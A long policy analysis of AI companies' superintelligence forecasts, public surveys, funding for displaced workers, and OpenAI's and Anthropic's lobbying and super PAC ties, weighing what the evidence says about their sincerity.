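O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argued in December 2025 that talk of superintelligence is "a strategy for power". By warning of a catastrophe, he wrote, the builders of AI make themselves indispensable as humanity's guardians, a role that requires huge investment and light regulation. The warnings also shift attention from present harms, such as software that directs and dismisses warehouse workers, to hypothetical ones. The usual forecast of human-level AI in five to 20 years supports this strategy because the date is close enough to justify spending now but still delays accountability.

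O'Sullivan's argument about timing now looks weak. A forecast that always stays two decades away is suspicious, but OpenAI's recent forecasts named particular years, and one has already proved correct. The rest of O'Sullivan's case holds even if the technology meets expectations. Warehouse workers need protection however capable AI becomes, and an accurate forecast can still be used to concentrate power. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) objects that the companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. This objection would be stronger if the companies were right. OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that major decisions about AGI should involve public consultation.

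Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Altman makes the danger sound too small. He summarises Altman's plan as solving alignment, making superintelligence cheap and widely available, and then trusting society to adapt, with no explanation of how to solve alignment, the hardest part. He reads the essay's reassuring ending as a request not to regulate OpenAI. But he also thinks an honest executive might stay vague because a far richer world will force painful choices between things people hold sacred, and whoever names those choices early gets attacked and gains nothing.

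Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the companies are nowhere near superintelligence but sincerely believe in it. He writes that the more he talks to people connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, the more convinced he is that futurist ideas drive their riskier behaviour, though he allows that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may also have played a part. Their sincerity does not reassure him, because people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race will worry less about the damage they do on the way.

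The evidence favours Newport on sincerity. People at these companies say much the same in private, or worse. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that once superintelligence arrives, he sees no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it better than everyone dying. A company would not choose that message for its marketing. This is one anonymous remark, but the survey of Anthropic's staff also supports Newport's view, with 91% expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Because such companies attract believers, the figure shows that the belief is widespread inside Anthropic, not that it is well founded.

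Newport is less persuasive about the technology. He wrote in September that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away" and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. About ten weeks later, one of those models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. That result should make anyone less sure of how far away superintelligence is, though it does not amount to superintelligence itself.

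### Does self-interest make a claim false?

A company's statement isn't false just because the company profits when people believe it, though many dismissals of company statements assume so. If a company would announce that superintelligence is near whether or not it was, the announcement carries no information, which economists call "babbling", and shouldn't change your estimate. The announcement should lower your estimate only if the company is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true.

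The charge of self-interest is also too easy to make, because it can explain both alarm and calm. O'Sullivan thinks companies play up the danger to gain power, and Mowshowitz thinks Altman plays it down to avoid regulation. Either could be right about a given speech, but we can't tell from the motive alone whether the alarm or the calm is exaggerated. OpenAI's low forecast of November 2025, for example, can be read in two ways. It seems to go against the company's interest, since investors prefer big discoveries to very small ones. But OpenAI published it in a post that asked governments to leave AI at its then-current level almost unregulated, and modest expectations support that request.

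Comparing the companies' forecasts with those of outsiders is more useful than guessing at motives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that sells no AI, expects smarter-than-human AI to cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade. Yet MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives a timetable much like the companies'. MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. So the forecast does not come only from people who profit from selling AI.

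MIRI's agreement is weaker evidence than a complete stranger's, though, because MIRI needs donors who take the danger seriously. O'Sullivan also shows that the ideas now current in the laboratories developed partly in the circle around MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, so MIRI and the laboratories may share the same mistakes. The best evidence is a result that anyone competent can check. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on what Anthropic gains from it, so the proofs of 2026 should persuade a sceptic more than three years of interviews.

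### What the public believes

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of *The AI expectations gap*. By 2030, 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39% of the public. On average, workers in the general public thought AI would be able to do 28% of their own work by then, while the staff said 75%. Anthropic's economists used their model of the economy to calculate the growth implied by each person's answers. The median for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. If sustained, those rates would double the size of the economy in about 13 years and less than four and a half years, respectively.

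Those answers show that the public doesn't dismiss the whole story as hype, since 5.4% would be an extraordinary rate for the United States. The two groups also reason alike. In both, people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link about equally strong. The groups differ in how capable they expect AI to become and how much time they think it saves. Among people who use AI at work, 26% of the public and 59% of the staff say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it. The staff may know something the public doesn't, or they may be generalising from programming, where AI is unusually good.

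Americans are much less willing to trust AI companies with decisions than to believe their forecasts. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a survey of 51,993 people that YouGov carried out in late 2025. It found that 15% trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. The federal government scored 20% and independent experts 43%. Anthropic paid for the survey and chose the questions, but it had little reason to invent a result so unflattering to itself.

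Independent polling gives a similar picture of public opinion. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the public is willing to use AI for daily chores but increasingly fears that it will erode human abilities and escape control. She called the difference between this outlook and the optimism of AI experts "night and day".

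Anthropic's survey suggests that more contact with the technology only partly closes that gap. People who use AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than other Americans did, and were less likely to want development slowed. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public overall.

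## How much do companies give towards the economic transition they describe?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for supporting people whose work AI takes over. Governments would carry out nearly everything in these plans, and most of the money would come from taxpayers or from new taxes. The companies, OpenAI's foundation and other donors have together promised several hundred million dollars for research, pilot programmes and grants to charities. Outsiders can trace only a small part of that to a named recipient, and they can't tell from the announcements how much has reached workers.

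### What OpenAI proposes

OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles its dealings with governments, wrote the 13-page "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). The paper came out on 6 April and compares the arrival of superintelligence with industrialisation, which led the United States to build new public protections. It warns that the gains could go to "a small number of firms like OpenAI", as quoted in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*.

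| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Left open | Congress, working with AI companies |
| Taxes on capital gains, AI profits and automated labour | Rich investors, and companies that profit from AI or automate work | Congress |
| Four-day-week pilots | Government for the incentives, employers for the wages | Governments, employers and unions |
| Portable benefits | Employers, workers or government, depending on the design | Lawmakers and benefit providers |
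| Automatic safety nets | Government | Congress and the states |

OpenAI does not commit to any of these ideas. It calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to change them or choose among them.

The tax proposals address a real problem. The United States funds Social Security largely through a tax on wages, so if income moves from workers to the owners of AI, the programme loses revenue even while the economy grows. OpenAI suggests raising taxes for the richest on capital gains (profits from selling shares and other assets), taxing companies' "sustained AI-driven returns", and looking at "taxes related to automated labor". OpenAI and its investors could end up paying all of these, which counts in the company's favour. But the paper gives no rates, so OpenAI loses very little by endorsing the taxes.

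The proposal on working hours is more specific. According to NDTV, OpenAI wants governments to encourage trials of a 32-hour week at full pay that "hold output and service levels constant". Cutting a 40-hour week to 32 hours without losing output means producing 25% more per hour. If AI supplies all of that increase, the employer pays the same wages for the same output, and staff receive the entire gain as free time. If AI supplies only 10%, output falls by 12%, and someone has to bear the loss. OpenAI could run such a trial with its own staff now, but it did not include one in its commitments.

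Portable benefits follow a person from job to job, so someone who loses a job keeps their health cover and pension plan. When indicators of job loss crossed set thresholds, the safety nets would start providing more flexible unemployment benefits, cash assistance and training vouchers, and they would stop once conditions settled. Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* lists unemployment rates and signs of regional or industry-specific displacement among the possible measures. Kydland and Prescott recommended this kind of rule, in which lawmakers fix the response before the emergency. The effect of such a rule depends mostly on its thresholds, which OpenAI leaves for others to choose.

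OpenAI committed to much less in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper. It said it would collect feedback, hold discussions at a new workshop in Washington from May, and fund research with grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in API credits. The credits pay for use of OpenAI's own models, so they cost the company less than their face value.

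OpenAI followed through on the grants. More than 400 people and organisations responded, and *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names the 14 projects OpenAI chose in August. They share $1 million, an average of about $71,000 each, plus the credits. The Tax Foundation will study how to tax an economy with more AI in it. The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits attached to the person, including "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes, and will identify the laws that would have to change. The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare ways of spreading ownership, from employee shares to social wealth funds. Several other projects have little to do with workers' incomes, such as one on hospital records in Brazil and one on AI that improves itself without control. The projects run for six months and report in 2027.

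### Public ownership of AI companies

The wealth fund is the most ambitious and least finished idea in OpenAI's paper. It would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to every citizen. The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide "how to best seed the Fund", in a passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. That decision determines whether AI companies share anything. If the government borrows money to buy OpenAI shares at the market price, the public gains a stake, but OpenAI gives up nothing and gains a large investor.

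Altman has made a more definite proposal elsewhere, which OpenAI's paper leaves out. Gardels quotes his suggestion that companies above a certain valuation pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares. A company worth $1 trillion would hand over $25 billion in shares in the first year. If it issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund kept them all, the public would own about 22% of the company after ten years and half after about 27.

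Senator Bernie Sanders wants to take half at once, an idea that the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026) describes as confiscating half the stock value of the top AI companies and placing it in a publicly owned fund. President Trump has also shown interest in public ownership, and Prospect remarks that an idea on which Trump, Sanders and Altman agree is "likely to be too good to be true". Their agreement is narrower than it seems, because a government could get a public stake by buying shares, taxing companies in shares or seizing half the shares, and the cost to OpenAI's owners would range from nothing to half of what they have. Altman's support for public ownership in general is therefore weak evidence of what he would accept.

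Even a generous fund might not replace lost wages. Prospect points out that US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. Replacing 1% of that would take about $120 billion a year. To raise that much, Altman's levy would have to apply to companies worth $4.8 trillion in total. Companies would pay the levy in shares, which the fund would have to sell before it could give people cash. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that government ownership would not by itself make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause, because policymakers would still have to agree on how to use the income and what to do if share prices fell.

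Prospect suspects that the fund might serve mainly to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". Even if nobody intends this, once every household receives a payment that depends on AI profits, a safety rule that lowers those profits also lowers the payment. A fund that held the whole stock market would weaken this effect, and OpenAI's version would hold shares in some companies outside the AI industry.

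### Anthropic's framework and research fund

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework, which matches measures to three levels of unemployment. At about 5%, the government would open investment accounts for a growing share of Americans, partly funded with shares in AI companies, and offer wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and pay for basic needs. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, much of the population would need a lasting replacement for wages.

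The framework includes numbers, unlike OpenAI's paper, and evidence that weakens its own case. Wage insurance did well in a US study, but Anthropic notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. It also concedes that investment accounts grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon. Anthropic would probably have left these points out if it had written the framework purely for publicity.

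Using unemployment as the main trigger is a weakness, because the unemployment rate can understate the harm to workers. People who give up looking for work drop out of the rate, and a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. Anthropic recognises this and recommends watching wages and labour force participation as well, but it doesn't say how far either would have to fall before the government acted.

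Anthropic goes somewhat further than OpenAI on who pays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it is "willing to help fund" its proposals, including some that private firms don't usually finance. The framework adds that Anthropic is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". Neither document specifies how large that share would be. For the worst case, when the money would matter most, Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" and lists candidates such as taxes on AI use and a basic income. In a personal essay also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

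Anthropic also says it would support rules to slow job losses in the 10% scenario, provided they apply to every company, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market". This advance promise is useful to a legislature drafting such a rule, but it gives workers no reassurance if the legislature does nothing.

Anthropic committed $350 million to the plan, with $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund and $150 million for a fellowship that places people early in their careers in communities across America. Fortune (2026) found few details about the $200 million when it reported on the launch. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) supplied many of them six weeks later. Most projects will receive between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund can pay for roughly seven to 40 of them. A year earlier, Anthropic was offering researchers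 $10,000 to $50,000 each. The company says it found many small grants hard to manage and can do the most good by funding large trials.

Some of these trials would pay people directly. Anthropic invites proposals for long-running basic income pilots and for guaranteed jobs in teaching, libraries and community health. These trials would still reach few people. If a $30 million pilot spent its whole budget on payments of $1,000 a month for three years, it could support 833 people. Such a trial is valuable for what a government could learn from it. In July the fund was still asking for proposals, so it had no grants or results to report.

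### RAISE US and the OpenAI Foundation

The largest joint effort is RAISE US, a nonprofit that Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched on 25 June. Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation as its main partners. RAISE US aims to raise $1 billion in multiyear commitments and had secured more than half at launch. The announcement lists more than two dozen other backers but doesn't give individual pledges, so readers can't use it to compare the companies' generosity. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

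Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) attributes the contribution to OpenAI's Foundation, the nonprofit that formally controls the company, though headlines credited OpenAI. The distinction matters for judging how much the business itself gives up.

Most of the RAISE US budget will pay for pilot programmes, which about 15 staff members and consultants will oversee. Maryland will offer recent school leavers a year of service in fields that need workers, such as healthcare. Arkansas is setting up an AI-powered careers service, and other states may test wage insurance. RAISE US has also agreed a $1 million partnership with the National Governors Association to help states develop AI policy.

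Retraining has a poor record, and Raimondo herself called past efforts "ineffective", which is a reason to run pilots before spending more. Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, told The New York Times that working with states to learn what helps different kinds of workers seemed "a pretty good thing to do". Retraining's poor record also limits what the money can achieve by itself, as does the size of the fund. The United States spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on higher education, training and unemployment insurance, according to the launch announcement, so $500 million is at most 0.25% of one year's spending. RAISE US will therefore make a large difference only if governments copy what works.

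The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest record of choosing recipients. Its People-First AI Fund, which began in 2025 with $50 million, awarded $40.5 million to 208 US nonprofits out of nearly 3,000 applicants, according to Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits*. The average grant was about $195,000, and nonprofits could spend the money as they chose. The recipients include digital literacy programmes, rural health projects and Indigenous media networks. Few of these groups exist to support people who have lost their jobs to AI.

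The Foundation has also made an initial commitment of $25 billion, 500 times as large. Granted AI, a directory of grants, describes the commitment's two purposes as curing diseases and finding technical ways to make AI safer and more beneficial. It would be wrong to count the $25 billion as help for displaced workers, although the Foundation also lists a programme on the economic future.

| Programme | Announced | Recipients named | What workers might receive |
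|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI policy grants | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | 14 organisations | Better policy, after research due in 2027 |
| Anthropic research fund | $200 million | None when applications opened in July | Income or jobs, if they take part in a trial |
| Anthropic fellowship | $150 million | None at launch | Paid places early in a career |
| RAISE US | Over $500 million from all funders | Four partner states and the National Governors Association | Training, careers advice and wage insurance |
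| People-First AI Fund | $50 million | 208 nonprofits, sharing $40.5 million | Services from local charities |

Recipients who have been chosen may not have been paid yet. The People-First AI Fund is the most likely of the five to have delivered most of its money, because it planned to pay its first grants by the end of 2025. The delay elsewhere is partly reasonable, since a good trial takes more than six months to design, run and evaluate. But it is much too early for a politician or journalist to cite Anthropic's $200 million as help that workers have received.

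### How large is $200 million?

Anthropic raised roughly $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Its research fund equals about 0.25% of that sum, or 0.43% with the fellowship included. For a family that borrowed $400,000 to buy a house, the same proportions would mean giving away $1,000, or a little over $1,700.

Given this ratio, Anthropic can easily afford the fund, so by Spence's test it is weak evidence of sincerity. A company that didn't care about displaced workers might also spend $200 million to calm an angry public a few months before selling its shares.

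The ratio does not show that Anthropic is stingy. Investors supplied the $81 billion to fund the company's growth, and it is neither profit nor a year's income. Anthropic announced the fund five months before the sale and will spend it over a longer period. The ratio also leaves out the company's taxes and whatever it gave to RAISE US. OpenAI's $1 million in grants is one two-hundredth the size of Anthropic's fund, but that comparison is also unfair, because OpenAI's Foundation does most of the giving done under OpenAI's name.

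The ratio also can't show whether $200 million is enough, because that depends on what the money is for. It would pay for 4,000 of the largest research awards that Anthropic offered in 2025, and it could change what economists know about helping displaced workers. But it is tiny as a replacement for wages, since American workers earn $12 trillion a year, or $200 million in less than nine minutes.

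### Old ideas and missing mechanisms

Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, gives OpenAI's paper its most favorable review, calling it more visionary and comprehensive than anything politicians have produced. His main reason is the wealth fund. He argues that as machines do more of the work, income will go to whoever owns them, and the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of shares. He also warns readers to expect self-interest from technology companies.

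Two policy specialists who spoke to Goldman were more guarded. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate but thought its paper was useful for setting an agenda, because most governments still treat AI as a technology problem rather than a change in the structure of the economy. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, gave OpenAI credit for putting the ideas on paper but had heard them at nine Senate forums on AI in 2023 and 2024. "All of this was already said, all of it," she wrote. She thought the paper lacked mechanisms for putting the ideas into practice.

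The age of the ideas is a poor reason to reject them. Anthropic acknowledged that others had suggested many of the proposals on its own earlier list in other contexts, and a powerful company can help an old idea by backing it. Feliz's complaint about mechanisms is much stronger, because earlier versions of the wealth fund were more specific about funding. In 2025 the Office of Senator Kelly published a plan for an AI fund and proposed that the companies driving the technology pay for it. Altman's levy has a rate. OpenAI's paper came later than Kelly's plan but is vaguer about the part that would cost OpenAI money.

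A company should not write tax law, and OpenAI rightly wrote in August that technology companies should not make these choices alone. But it could say what tax rate it would accept, or pledge shares to a fund if Congress creates one. Congress would still make the decision, and the public could hold OpenAI to what it had said.

Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, similarly objects that OpenAI "could implement tomorrow" the structured ways it proposes for the public to help decide how AI should behave. He also treats OpenAI's whole paper as advertising, which is too harsh. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, a frequent critic of OpenAI, told Goldman that the suggestions on audits and incident reports were good and that the paper improved on the company's earlier, vaguer ones. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought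 such large reforms would fail unless the industry spent its lobbying money to support them, and its political spending has often worked against them.

### Research paid for by AI companies

Much of the money in the table pays for research, so its value depends on whether researchers can reach conclusions that their funders dislike. Funders can shape the findings by choosing the questions, so they rarely need to alter results. Researchers who hope for another grant may also choose questions that suit the funder, without being asked.

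The terms of the grants offer some protection against the companies' influence. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) told applicants to name a proposal from the company's paper that they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". Applicants can therefore criticise OpenAI's ideas, but they have to start from them. Anthropic is also willing to fund proposals outside its own five priorities, which include comparing taxes on AI companies' profits and on computing. RAISE US accepts no corporate money for its Policy Lab, which develops its recommendations, but it still depends on corporate donors for much of its other work.

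The same few people and funders also appear in several of these projects. Raimondo runs RAISE US and co-chairs a commission on AI and work organised by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute. Google funds the commission, and OpenAI has since given it one of the 14 grants. Commission member Harry Holzer told The New York Times that the group would not hesitate to discuss money, and he mentioned a tax on excess profits. If the commission recommends such a tax, that will be good evidence of its independence.

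RAISE US has already published one finding that seems awkward for its funders. In November it reported with the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) attributes the gap to slower hiring. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report names AI as a possible cause.

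The finding is a weaker test of independence than it first appears. An AI company may dislike being blamed for missing jobs, but its product appeals to employers because it can do people's work. RAISE US needs the public to believe in the problem it exists to solve. The head of the Burning Glass Institute sits on its advisory board, and the institute calls itself a "lead partner". None of this makes the figure wrong, but the figure depends on the choice of trend, because missing jobs are the difference between actual employment and a projection. Higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could also have caused such a gap.

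*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper written without AI company funding, compares new graduates by how exposed their college subjects are to AI. Among the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries. The paper does not confirm the figure of 1.5 million and covers only people starting their careers, but it is consistent with the report's account of employers hiring fewer newcomers.

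## Does what companies lobby for match what they say?

Lobbying is a useful check on a company's public statements because it costs money and commits the company to a position on a specific proposal. OpenAI has said since 2023 that governments should regulate powerful AI. For most of the next three years, it opposed or tried to soften the main bills that would have done so. In May and June 2026, it changed course and backed safety laws in three states. Anthropic's lobbying has matched its public statements more closely, though it too asked California to weaken a bill.

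### From SB 1047 to SB 315

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and report incidents, and made them liable for catastrophic harm. Salvaggio points out that Altman had recommended similar precautions to Congress. *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (Nemitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed the bill anyway, arguing that it threatened AI's growth and could drive engineers out of the state. Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk of xAI supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

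On Salvaggio's sympathetic reading, OpenAI objected to a state making these rules, or to the details, but not to the goal. OpenAI did argue in 2024 that the federal government should be in charge, but its next actions fit that reading badly. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to override state laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that OpenAI also supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have blocked these laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. A company that wanted the same safeguards from Washington would probably have made them a condition of its support. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, and the Senate removed it that summer.

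In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Nemitz cites the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had helped to weaken the code on copyright and discrimination. He also recalls Altman's threat in May 2023 to leave the EU if OpenAI could not meet the Act's requirements. Altman withdrew the threat within days.

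OpenAI (2026) says in its June public policy agenda that it was the first US company to sign the code. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta's refusal suggests that even the softened code imposed some burden. Still, when a company signs a code it helped to soften, it shows only that it accepts the softened version.

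California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill about publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it in September, but OpenAI did not. In August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had asked Newsom to treat any company that had signed the EU code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency, as already complying with the state's rules. OpenAI had signed both, so it would have had few new duties under this proposal.

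Encode AI, which campaigned for SB 53, accused OpenAI of intimidation. While legislators were still debating the bill, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as part of its legal fight with Musk. According to Goldman, OpenAI implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode, and Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for targeting critics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, that it was fair to ask who funded the group, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Questions about Encode's funding would explain a demand for financial records. But Calvin said OpenAI also wanted his private messages with California legislators, and those questions explain that demand less well.

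New York's RAISE Act was also weakened. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to loosen its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to SB 53, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had substantial input into both laws. Lehane told Bordelon that OpenAI wanted large states to copy one another's laws until they amounted to a national standard, a plan Lehane calls "reverse federalism". He said those states were going to pass some kind of regulation, and the question was what kind.

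Lehane's remark makes OpenAI's support for the two laws weaker evidence that the company wants regulation. If OpenAI expected regulation anyway, it would back the mildest acceptable version whether or not it wanted any. Bordelon describes the laws as weak and creating little new liability.

Illinois is a better test. In spring 2026 OpenAI backed a bill there that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees objected, and within weeks OpenAI had stopped backing that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. SB 315 adds mandatory third-party audits to rules like those California and New York had passed. Even Calvin told Politico he was pleasantly surprised. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in mid-May, before the legislature passed it, when the company's support could still make a difference.

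| Measure | OpenAI | Others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Opposed, 2024 | Meta opposed; Anthropic gave guarded support after amendments; Musk supported | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Supported, 2025 | Anthropic's chief executive opposed | Senate removed it, summer 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Lobbied on the text, then signed, 2025 | Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed; xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused | In use |
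| California SB 53 | Sought exemptions, August 2025; backed the law by June 2026 | Anthropic endorsed, September 2025 | Law, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Lobbied on the text; backed the law by June 2026 | A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed | Law in weaker form, December 2025 |
| Illinois liability shield | Backed, then dropped, spring 2026 | | OpenAI turned to SB 315 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Endorsed, May 2026 | The same group opposed | Legislature passed it, 2026 |

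By September, OpenAI was backing four more California bills, covering independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots. Newsom signed two of them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

### Leading the Future

While OpenAI's lobbyists were negotiating with states, its president was funding a campaign against some of the politicians who wanted stricter laws, through a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. The network began in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised funding, and it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, modelled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. Fairshake built up a very large fund, supported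 friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against hostile ones to deter other politicians from opposing the industry.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the Leading the Future network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, about a third of what the network had raised at the time, according to The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group. Lehane advised on setting up the network. Transformer reports that people in AI policy believe he also picked Vlasto to help lead it, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

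At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the network. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 June, says that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations". Its most quoted line is "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." The statement does not mention Lehane's part in founding the network.

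Transformer then published text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the network's advocacy arm. On 3 May Leamer had written that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". When later asked how the leaders divided the work, he wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. The two men run Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI.

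Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make the decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI, and that Lehane had been consulted at the start but was not currently involved.

Most of these statements can be true together. Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, and the Brockmans could truthfully say they had never donated to Build American AI even if their money reached it through Leading the Future. Leamer's claim that the funders have a say is harder to dismiss, since he had no obvious reason to invent it, but he did not say that OpenAI had made any particular decision. Federal filings list the super PACs' donors, but Build American AI does not have to disclose its own.

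The network's later positions are also inconclusive. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after OpenAI had, and after the bill had passed. Leading the Future came to support the RAISE Act, although the two groups had run a $10 million campaign in 2025 for a federal law that would override state laws. The timing could mean that OpenAI influenced the network, or that both were responding to the same voters. The network continued to oppose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. CNBC reports that Bores had wanted a stronger version than the one Hochul signed.

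OpenAI's statement also said that groups campaigning on AI should not use astroturfing, which disguises paid advocacy as a grassroots movement. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) repeats an allegation from The Intercept that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

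Employees kept up the pressure in July, when a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had already retreated in private by then. Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million in total, but in June Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become and that he had no plans to give more. Lovely (2026) credits the staff with forcing the decision in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. The public learned of it on 30 September from The New York Times.

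The evidence doesn't go as far as the Tech Oversight Project, which calls OpenAI's claim of separation a lie and describes the company and the network as "two sides of the same coin". Nobody has shown that OpenAI donated to the network, and by June the two seemed to disagree about whether Bores belonged in Congress, since OpenAI had backed the law he was best known for. But OpenAI's statement was meant to answer questions about the relationship, so it should have mentioned that the company's chief lobbyist helped design the network. The omission made the statement less reliable, though it didn't make any sentence in it false.

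### Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic has spent company money openly. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the company gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours stronger safeguards. Super PACs tied to the nonprofit support candidates in both parties. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, and that Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the Public First network.

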